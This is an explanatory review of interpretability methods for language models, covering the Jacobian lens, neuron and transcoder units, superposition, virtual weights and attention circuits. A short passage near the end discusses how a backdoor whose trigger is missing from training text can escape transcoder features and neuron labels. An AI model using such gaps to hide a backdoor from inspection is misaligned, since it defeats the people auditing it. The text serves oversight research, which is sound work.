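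A stream with two dimensions is enough to show the difference. Suppose that in the final layer the first coordinate is the score of "rain" and the second is the score of "summer". A neuron in a middle layer has the output vector (1, 0), so direct projection labels it "rain". But a later ReLU neuron takes the first coordinate as its input, with a weight of 1, and adds four times its own activation to the second coordinate. It is active in half of all contexts. In those contexts, a nudge of 0.01 to the first coordinate raises the score of "summer" by 0.04, and in the others the nudge leaves that score alone. The average effect is 2 per unit, so

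$$J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Summer" now scores 2 and "rain" scores 1, and the neuron's label changes. In any single context, though, the true effect on "summer" is either 4 or 0.

Part of the lens's advantage in middle layers comes from this correction for later processing, and part comes from counting later tokens. Neel Nanda (2026) explains the second part in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as they process the name. The word "basketball" is very unlikely to come directly after "Jordan" but quite likely to come a few words later. A method that looks only for the next token is therefore unlikely to detect it, whereas the J-lens averages over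 later positions too. In the paper's quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so Nanda attributes most of the measured gain to the later tokens. However, when Gurnee and colleagues inspected the readings by eye, they found the restricted versions better in somewhat earlier layers.

Belrose and colleagues had already tried to correct for later layers in another way. Their tuned lens is a matrix and a constant for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training rewards guessing the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final output and miss the intermediate steps. If a model holds "nine" in a middle layer on its way to computing "seven", the tuned lens can learn that "nine" often leads to "seven" and give "seven"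 as the reading. The Jacobian measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of the vector, too little to set off the further computation.

In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the next piece of the word. Neither number appeared in the output.

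Experiments that swap one vector for another also support the labels. In one, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. It chose soccer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" in the stream, the model answered "Rugby". Across many such trials, the swapped-in word was among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time. This is stronger evidence for a label than a plausible list of words, which may name something that merely tends to accompany what the vector represents.

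Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and don't know how well their results carry over to smaller ones. Nanda replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reports that as few as ten 128-token prompts seem to be enough to compute a useful lens. An unsigned tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, tested a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was again concentrated in the middle layers, but neither lens showed much on the two hardest sets of questions, which were about poetry and associations.

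### What a list of tokens cannot express

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens can identify only concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits, which may well have a direction for the number twenty-two but has no token for it. A list of tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how they are related.

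Some information is missing from the readings. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked for the part of speech, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases, but in a form that the lens missed the first time. In general, the few J-lens vectors active at a time account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. A weight can therefore carry something important between two units even if neither unit has a sensible list of tokens.

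The readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian is too crude so far from the output. Some of the noise comes from the method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes the gradient calculation to limit the build-up of errors. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a computation. For a neuron at the very start of a model, it may be easier to start from the input and multiply the token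 embeddings by the neuron's input weights.

An output vector's label also depends partly on which prompts the researcher chose, because $J_\ell$ is an average over them, even though the vector itself is a fixed part of the weights. Elie stresses this dependence in *J-space, open models*, which reports experiments that an AI agent largely ran and wrote up.

For the study of weights, the most important limit of a lens is that it labels the ends of connections but not the connections themselves. Nanda distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. It can show that "nine" is present in one layer and "seven" in a later one, but finding out how the model got from one to the other still requires examining the weights between them.

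### The "John" neuron

A neuron's two labels can be very different. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both when the model is dealing with John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is dealing with the author of the fourth Gospel.

This neuron looks like a jumble of computer security and the New Testament when judged by what makes it fire, but what it adds has one simple function, which is to help produce the word "John". The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. A likely reason is that such descriptions come from the text around the point where the neuron fires, and a neuron that helps to produce a word often fires before the word has appeared.

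The neuron has a further complication, which affects how to read the signs of its weights. The MLP neurons in Llama are more elaborate than the ones described so far. Each has two input vectors, a gate vector $g$ and an "up" vector $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u).$$

SiLU is another smooth variant of ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and is roughly equal to its input for large positive ones. The gate thus determines whether the neuron is on, and the other factor determines how much it adds and with which sign. If $x\cdot g$ is 2 and $x\cdot u$ is −3, the activation is about −5.3. If $x\cdot g$ is −5 and $x\cdot u$ is still −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.1.

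Neuron 2760's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds $-w$ instead of its output vector $w$, and $-w$ promotes "John". Someone who projected $w$ into the vocabulary and read the top of the list would mislabel the neuron, because the relevant tokens are at the bottom.

The same goes for the neuron's connections to later neurons. Suppose that the dot product of $w$ with a later neuron's input vector is 0.6. When neuron 2760 has an activation of −5.3, it changes the later neuron's input by −3.2, which is inhibition. Reading the positive dot product as excitation would get this effect backwards, even if the labels are correct. This can't happen in a network of ordinary ReLU neurons, because their activations are never negative.

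To interpret the connections into neuron 2760, we have to know in which contexts it fires. Each earlier unit has two connections to it, one through the gate vector and one through the up vector. The label "fires when the text calls for the name of a certain cracking program, or of a certain evangelist" explains why a unit that responds to talk of passwords would be connected to it, while "adds John" doesn't. Interpreting a connection between two neurons therefore usually requires describing when the sending neuron fires, what it adds, and what the receiving neuron responds to.

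The neuron adds the same thing in both contexts because it has only one output vector. The more important finding is that this vector has a recognisable meaning, though only at the level of words, since the program and the evangelist have little in common apart from the name. The neuron's position also makes it a favourable example. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a neuron in layer 28 is close to the output, where promoting a token is a natural function. A neuron in layer 10 acts mostly through other neurons, and the tokens on its list may be several steps removed from its direct effects.

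In their practical work, Shone and Dunlap, or an AI agent working for them, choose neurons by looking at each neuron's top passages, automated description and J-lens readings together.

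## Whether the ends should be neurons or learned features

A label for a unit is useful only if the unit has one meaning. If channel 37 is polysemantic, responding to both car windows and cat faces, a strong weight from it to a later neuron may be there for the windows, the faces or both. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

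Because of neurons like these, much of the field stopped using neurons as its units and trained second models to find better units, called learned features. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been adequate all along, or nearly so. The choice matters for reading weights because a connection between two learned features comes partly from the second model, while a connection between two neurons comes from the network itself.

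### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity and hypothesize that superposition causes it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and needs to represent six features. Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can switch on its own pair. For example, a car switches on neurons 1 and 2, and a cat switches on neurons 1 and 3. Each neuron responds to three features and so looks polysemantic, but the active pair still identifies the feature. This works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If a car appears together with the feature that uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on, and the result looks the same as a cat together with the feature that uses neurons 2 and 4.

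A later neuron can detect cars by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 for a car and 0 for any of the other five features on its own. Its weight from neuron 1 is 1. A cat detector in the same layer would also have a weight of 1 from neuron 1, so that weight isn't about cars or cats until we see which other weight goes with it. Under superposition, then, a complete list of what every neuron responds to would still not let us read the weights one at a time.

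Neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three: features that don't overlap but lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, features that the network represents non-linearly, and compositional representations that aren't made of features. The first is the simplest. If neurons can take negative values, "car" might be (1, 1) and "cat" might be (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both cars and cats, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the two features without overlap.

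Bricken and colleagues give another reason, which comes from how language models learn. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty, but otherwise it can only divide its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. The team had tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. They then gave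 up on changing the architecture and worked on ordinary networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the matching directions:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

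Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are biases, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat x$ and $x$ plus a penalty on the sum of feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would have six features, and the direction for "car" would point equally along neurons 1 and 2.

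Recovering six numbers from four is impossible in general and becomes feasible only if the six are assumed to be sparse, meaning mostly zero. Stronger algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might find features the network itself cannot extract. An autoencoder has nearly the same form as an MLP block, so its ability to extract features should be similar.

"Towards Monosemanticity" applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It used 8 billion activation vectors to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. It focused on the autoencoder with 4,096 features and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron, by contrast, scored 0 out of 14 on the interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

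### Transcoders and the weights between features

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in the network. To connect a feature before an MLP block with a feature after it, we still have to trace its effect through the block's neurons, and that effect depends on which neurons are active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole block. It takes the block's input and learns to predict the block's output, using many sparsely active features in place of the neurons.

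Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the stream. If feature $s$ is in an earlier layer than feature $t$, its direct contribution to the input of $t$ is

$$a_s(x)\,(d_s\cdot e_t).$$

The activation $a_s(x)$ changes with the text, but the dot product doesn't. The calculation is the same as for two neurons, with the transcoder's vectors in place of rows and columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$. The model's embedding, attention and unembedding matrices are unchanged. The formula leaves out normalisation, and a connection through an attention head must also include that head's $W_{OV}$.

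In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When they kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit sums, they could interpret most of the connections between them. One feature, for instance, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and its weights promote answers that end in 5. Without such a restriction, interference between features often made the weights much harder to interpret.

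The same paper compared transcoders with thresholded neurons, whose activations are set to zero if they fall below a cut-off. The researchers tried a range of cut-offs, because stronger activations are easier to interpret but removing the weak ones damages the model. Both cross-layer and ordinary transcoders gave a substantially better trade-off than neurons at any cut-off.

But a transcoder is only an approximation. The largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced the model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the team had left out those on which the model was very confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

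The approximation can also have different wiring from the original. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to understand, but it can't show that Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature in the longer version, and that the two kinds then reinforced each other. To the extent that the model works as the longer version shows, the cross-layer transcoder's weights misdescribe it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their conclusions by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

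### Reading a feature from its weights

Transcoder features need labels too, and these usually come from the texts that activate the features. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) obtained some labels from weights instead. Their method, WeightLens, goes through the layers in order, starting with the first.

For each feature, it multiplies the token embeddings by the encoder vector to give every token a score, and keeps the tokens whose scores are outliers (at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model). It also computes the feature's connections from all features in earlier layers. When a connection is an outlier, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates for the later one. It then runs each candidate token through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature in layer 5 gets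 the candidate "Monday" from the embeddings and "Tuesday" through a strong connection from layer 2. If only "Monday" activates the feature, its description is "Monday".

Because of the last step, the method doesn't rely entirely on weights, but it needs no collection of text and no second language model to write descriptions. It can also add the tokens that the feature promotes, although it can't check them.

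WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On samples of about 250 features per layer, its descriptions specified inputs that would activate the feature as well as or better than descriptions based on activating texts. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on everything else, as one would expect if many features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't capture.

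WeightLens is limited to features that respond to certain tokens whatever the context. These are common in early layers, but in Gemma and Llama they become rare in the middle layers, where a reader of hidden weights most needs help. In layer 12 of Gemma, most features depend heavily on context and WeightLens can label few of them, even though only about six are active at a time, which ought to make them easy to interpret. Descriptions based on activating texts were also poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't label, so the difficulty doesn't come only from relying on weights.

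### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, objected that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Some had treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, but these lack the privileged basis that the activations have before multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$. Ameisen and colleagues had tested neurons only with thresholding, so they never tried their tracing method on the intact neurons.

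The test case was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers scored every neuron's importance, kept the top ones, and fixed the others at their average activations. If the model still prefers the right verb by about the usual margin, the chosen neurons are sufficient. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

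Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features until the researchers changed how they scored importance. The standard method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy. Their replacement, RelP, computes a single gradient and holds each non-linear step fixed at its behaviour on that input. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly, which is as sparse as the circuits of autoencoder features.

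They also repeated a well-known transcoder experiment using neurons instead of transcoder features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model output the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

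These results concern behaviour on particular inputs more than weights. In a further test, the researchers traced the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to recover over 80% of the agreement behaviour. They calculated each connection's strength for a given input, so it depends on activations and attention patterns as well as the weights.

In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the positive and negative sides of a gated neuron count separately. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect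 "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination arbitrary.

He also re-examines the evidence for superposition from InceptionV1. Besides the cat-and-car neuron, *Zoom In* had described a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata, who co-wrote it, says they thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Those later neurons would need weights that pick out the combination, as the car detector does in the four-neuron example. According to Cammarata, nothing in the network does this, and he never saw another circuit of the kind. So the best-known example of superposition in a circuit fails this test. This doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, and it bears more on why unrelated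 things share neurons than on whether they do.

When he retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons represented broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would have predicted more neurons that represent mixtures of unrelated categories.

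Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, measured how much of a model's computation depends on weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks (the experts). On each run, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then sorted each neuron's strong firings into modes by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron, for example, has to do with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

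Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text usually differs from the description in obvious ways. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

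Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds when it fires rather than what makes it fire, as with the "John" neuron. They labelled output vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can fire for two unrelated reasons and make the same contribution both times. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

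Neurons have also proved useful in practice. In a second article, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons, and how many concepts

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each had to keep per token if its loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in every family of dense models,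 meaning those without experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Tigges and colleagues used also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token alongside the selected experts, and they left it untouched. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by a standard clustering method instead of by expert, so part of their apparent selectivity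 came from the sorting of tokens among experts.

Two hundred thousand neurons could each have one clear function, so none of this shows that the neurons are meaningless. But Arora and colleagues already describe the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as an obstacle for human readers, and here the problem gets worse as models grow. Transcoders have far fewer active units per token, but they introduce the errors described above.

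The percentages of neurons with one meaning are harder to settle, because they depend on what counts as one concept. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. We could count this as one concept with offshoots or as three concepts. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, and on whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice. He offers the 90% only as a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by classifying what a neuron computes before asking whether its inputs are similar. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since, but part of the gap between 1.7% and 90% must come from the different standards.

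Results also depend on the texts tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that the point of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests trying neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron may mean something different in these texts than it does in ordinary prose.

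### What each choice means for a weight

If most neurons do have one main job, they can serve as the ends. The virtual weight between two neurons is an exact product of numbers stored in the model, so researchers can compute it without training anything else and follow how it changes as the model trains. But each sign of a gated neuron has its own job, so we have to read the weight separately for each sign. If a neuron has several modes, the same weight applies in all of them. The Colorado neuron, for example, will tend to excite the same neurons when it responds to tornadoes, unless other neurons compensate.

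Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression more and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that's right, a virtual weight can connect two neurons with clear meanings and still partly reflect accidental overlap between directions in the stream.

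A weight between transcoder features connects units that researchers designed to have one meaning each, so it may be possible to read it directly as a relation between two concepts. But the weight belongs to the replacement model, so someone has to check that reading against the original. Features also have many more weights between them than neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million features for their much smaller 18-layer model, which gives about 47 trillion such pairs if the features are spread evenly over the layers.

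The difference matters most for behaviour that no one has seen yet, such as a backdoor. A transcoder learns its features from a collection of text. If the backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, training does not encourage the transcoder to learn a feature for it, and the relevant computation may end up in the reconstruction error, which is not represented in the weights between features. The connections between neurons in the original network still include this computation, but the neurons' labels also come from ordinary text and may not cover the trigger.

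## Connections that no single weight tensor stores

After labeling two units, we often can't look up the weight between them because no such weight is stored. The weight file of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has no entry for any pair of neurons in different layers. To find out how one neuron in such a pair affects the other, we have to combine numbers from several stored tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix or the four-dimensional array of a convolutional layer).

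Such indirect interactions have four common sources:

- **Addition through a residual stream.** A neuron in a transformer can directly affect any neuron in a later block, however many blocks lie between them.
- **Convolutions stored as several factors.** Some networks split a convolution into a step that filters each channel separately and a step that mixes the channels at each position. With a 3 by 3 window and 256 channels in and out, this takes 67,840 stored numbers instead of 589,824. The weight from one channel to another at a given position is then the product of two stored numbers.
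- **Bottleneck layers.** These squeeze many channels into a few before expanding them again. Going from 192 channels to 32 with a 5 by 5 window normally takes 153,600 weights, but only 15,872 if a 1 by 1 convolution first reduces the 192 channels to 16.
- **Intermediate neurons that act almost linearly.** If a ReLU neuron is active on nearly every relevant input, its incoming and outgoing weights behave like a single weight.

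Multiplying the stored weights gives the exact connection only if nothing non-linear comes between them. A factored convolution with no ReLU between its steps meets this condition, and the residual stream nearly does. For bottlenecks with a ReLU and for intermediate neurons, the product is an approximation.

### The virtual weight between two neurons

Suppose that neuron A has the output vector (2, −1, 0) and a later neuron B has the input vector (1, 1, 3). When A's activation is $a$, it adds $a\,(2,-1,0)$ to the stream. The embedding and the other layers add vectors of their own, and we can call their sum $r$. B takes the dot product of its input vector with the whole stream:

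$$\big(r + a\,(2,-1,0)\big)\cdot(1,1,3) = r\cdot(1,1,3) + a\,(2-1+0) = r\cdot(1,1,3) + a.$$

Each unit of A's activation therefore adds 1 to B's input, so the virtual weight from A to B is 1. The model stores A's vector in one matrix and B's in another, but no tensor has an entry for the pair. Neither the number of layers between A and B nor a rotation of the stream changes the virtual weight.

For two whole MLP blocks, the matrix product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ gives all the virtual weights, where $W_{\text{out}}$ comes from the earlier block and $W_{\text{in}}$ from the later one. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 and describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer with MLP blocks four times as wide as the stream, there are 100 earlier neurons and 100 later ones for every stream dimension.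 With so few dimensions, the model can't set all the virtual weights independently, so some may exist only because neurons have to share dimensions.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of product to connect transcoder features in an image model. The transcoders keep only the 1,024 features with the largest inputs at each layer, so a positive virtual weight can raise a feature's input without making the feature active.

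### Direct effects and total effects

The virtual weight covers only what A itself adds to B's input. Suppose a ReLU neuron C between A and B has the input vector (1, 0, 0), the output vector (0, 1, 1) and a bias of −6.5, and the stream starts as (1, 0, −1). The virtual weight from A to C is 2, and the one from C to B is 4.

If A's activation is 3, C's input is 1 + 6 − 6.5 = 0.5, so C is active. A small increase in A then raises B's input by 9 times that amount, with 1 coming from the direct connection and 2 × 4 = 8 coming through C. If A's activation is 2, C's input is negative and C outputs zero, so only the direct effect of 1 remains.

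An intermediate neuron can also cancel A's direct effect on B. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons delete information from the stream. If such a neuron removed A's contribution before B received it, A would have almost no total effect on B, but the virtual weight would still be 1.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this a general objection. It argues that the stream being a sum doesn't make the effects of a change predictable. If someone adds a vector at one layer, the later layers respond to it non-linearly, and everything they add changes. Being a sum of earlier outputs also isn't unique to the residual stream. In a network without one, each layer's state is still a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest.

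The objection is correct about total effects, which virtual weights don't measure. It does mean that we have to test whether virtual weights predict the results of an intervention, because we can't tell from the architecture.

Normalisation affects even the direct connection. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that virtual weights are exact only in models without normalisation, such as the ones they study. A typical transformer divides the stream by its overall size, which changes with the input. In the example with A at 3, the stream that reaches B is (7, −2.5, −0.5), with a root-mean-square size of about 4.3. Dividing by this reduces A's contribution to B from 3 to 0.70 and C's from 2 to 0.47. Their signs and ratio stay the same, so we can still compare the connections into one neuron on one input. Elhage and colleagues caution that paths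 through different sets of layers are harder to compare.

### Where an attention head attends, and what it moves

Information can pass between token positions only through attention, so any connection between positions must include an attention head. Each head stores four matrices: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). Elhage and colleagues multiply them in pairs, because the separate matrices have an effect only through these products.

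The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top},$$

apart from a constant scale. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position $i$ into the positive attention values $a_{ij}$, which add up to 1. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, determines what the head moves. Both products are as large as the stream is wide in each direction, but Loftus and colleagues point out that their rank is low. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream.

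In a one-layer transformer with no MLP block, we can write both circuits as matrices whose rows and columns correspond to tokens. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, then each entry of $W_E W_{QK} W_E^{\top}$ measures how strongly a given current token attends to a given earlier token. Each entry of $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ measures how attending to a given earlier token affects the score of a possible next token.

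Elhage and colleagues use these matrices to explain how such a model completes names. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. In some heads, the QK circuit makes "R" attend to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit then raises the score of "alph". Most heads mainly do some kind of copying. In one 12-head model, 10 heads did a significant amount of copying.

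The matrices also explain mistakes that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head helps produce both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The OV circuit's output does not depend on the current token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

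Two neurons can also interact through a head. Suppose A is active at an earlier position and B is at the current one. A's contribution to B's input is

$$a\;a_{ij}\;\big(w_A W_{OV}\big)\cdot w_B,$$

where $w_A$ is A's output vector and $w_B$ is B's input vector. Imagine a head whose OV matrix takes the second coordinate of the stream, reverses its sign and puts it in the third coordinate. It turns A's (2, −1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), which has a dot product of 3 with B's (1, 1, 3). If the head gives A's position an attention value of 0.5, each unit of A's activation adds 1.5 to B's input. The 3 comes from the weights and never changes, while the 0.5 depends on the text.

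A pair of neurons therefore has one virtual weight for the direct path and another for each head between them. Elhage and colleagues compare the heads to the relative positions in a convolutional network, where a pair of channels has a separate weight for each position.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* writes out a complete one-layer transformer in this way, with a transcoder in place of its MLP block. Five families of virtual weights are ordinary linear connections:

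- from tokens and positions directly to features
- from tokens and positions directly to logits
- from tokens and positions to features through a head
- from tokens and positions to logits through a head
- from features to logits

The QK weights are the sixth family, and each one connects a pair of inputs to an attention score. The model has no normalisation, so the rewritten version reproduces the original exactly once the transcoder's error is added back.

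### Composition between heads

In deeper models, an attention head can change the input of a later one. Tan and colleagues list three pathways from any earlier component into a head: through its queries, its keys or its values. When the earlier component is also a head, Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

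Their best-known example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later reaches "Ada" again, and that each name is a single token. The model can predict "Byron" in four steps:

1. At "Byron", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a transformed copy of "Ada" to the stream.
2. A head in the second layer calculates its keys from the stream, so its key at "Byron" now contains information about "Ada".
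3. At the second "Ada", the later head's query matches this key, and the head attends to "Byron".
4. The later head's OV circuit raises the score of the token it attends to, which is "Byron".

The part of the attention score that makes this work is

$$x_i\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}x_{j-1}^{\top},$$

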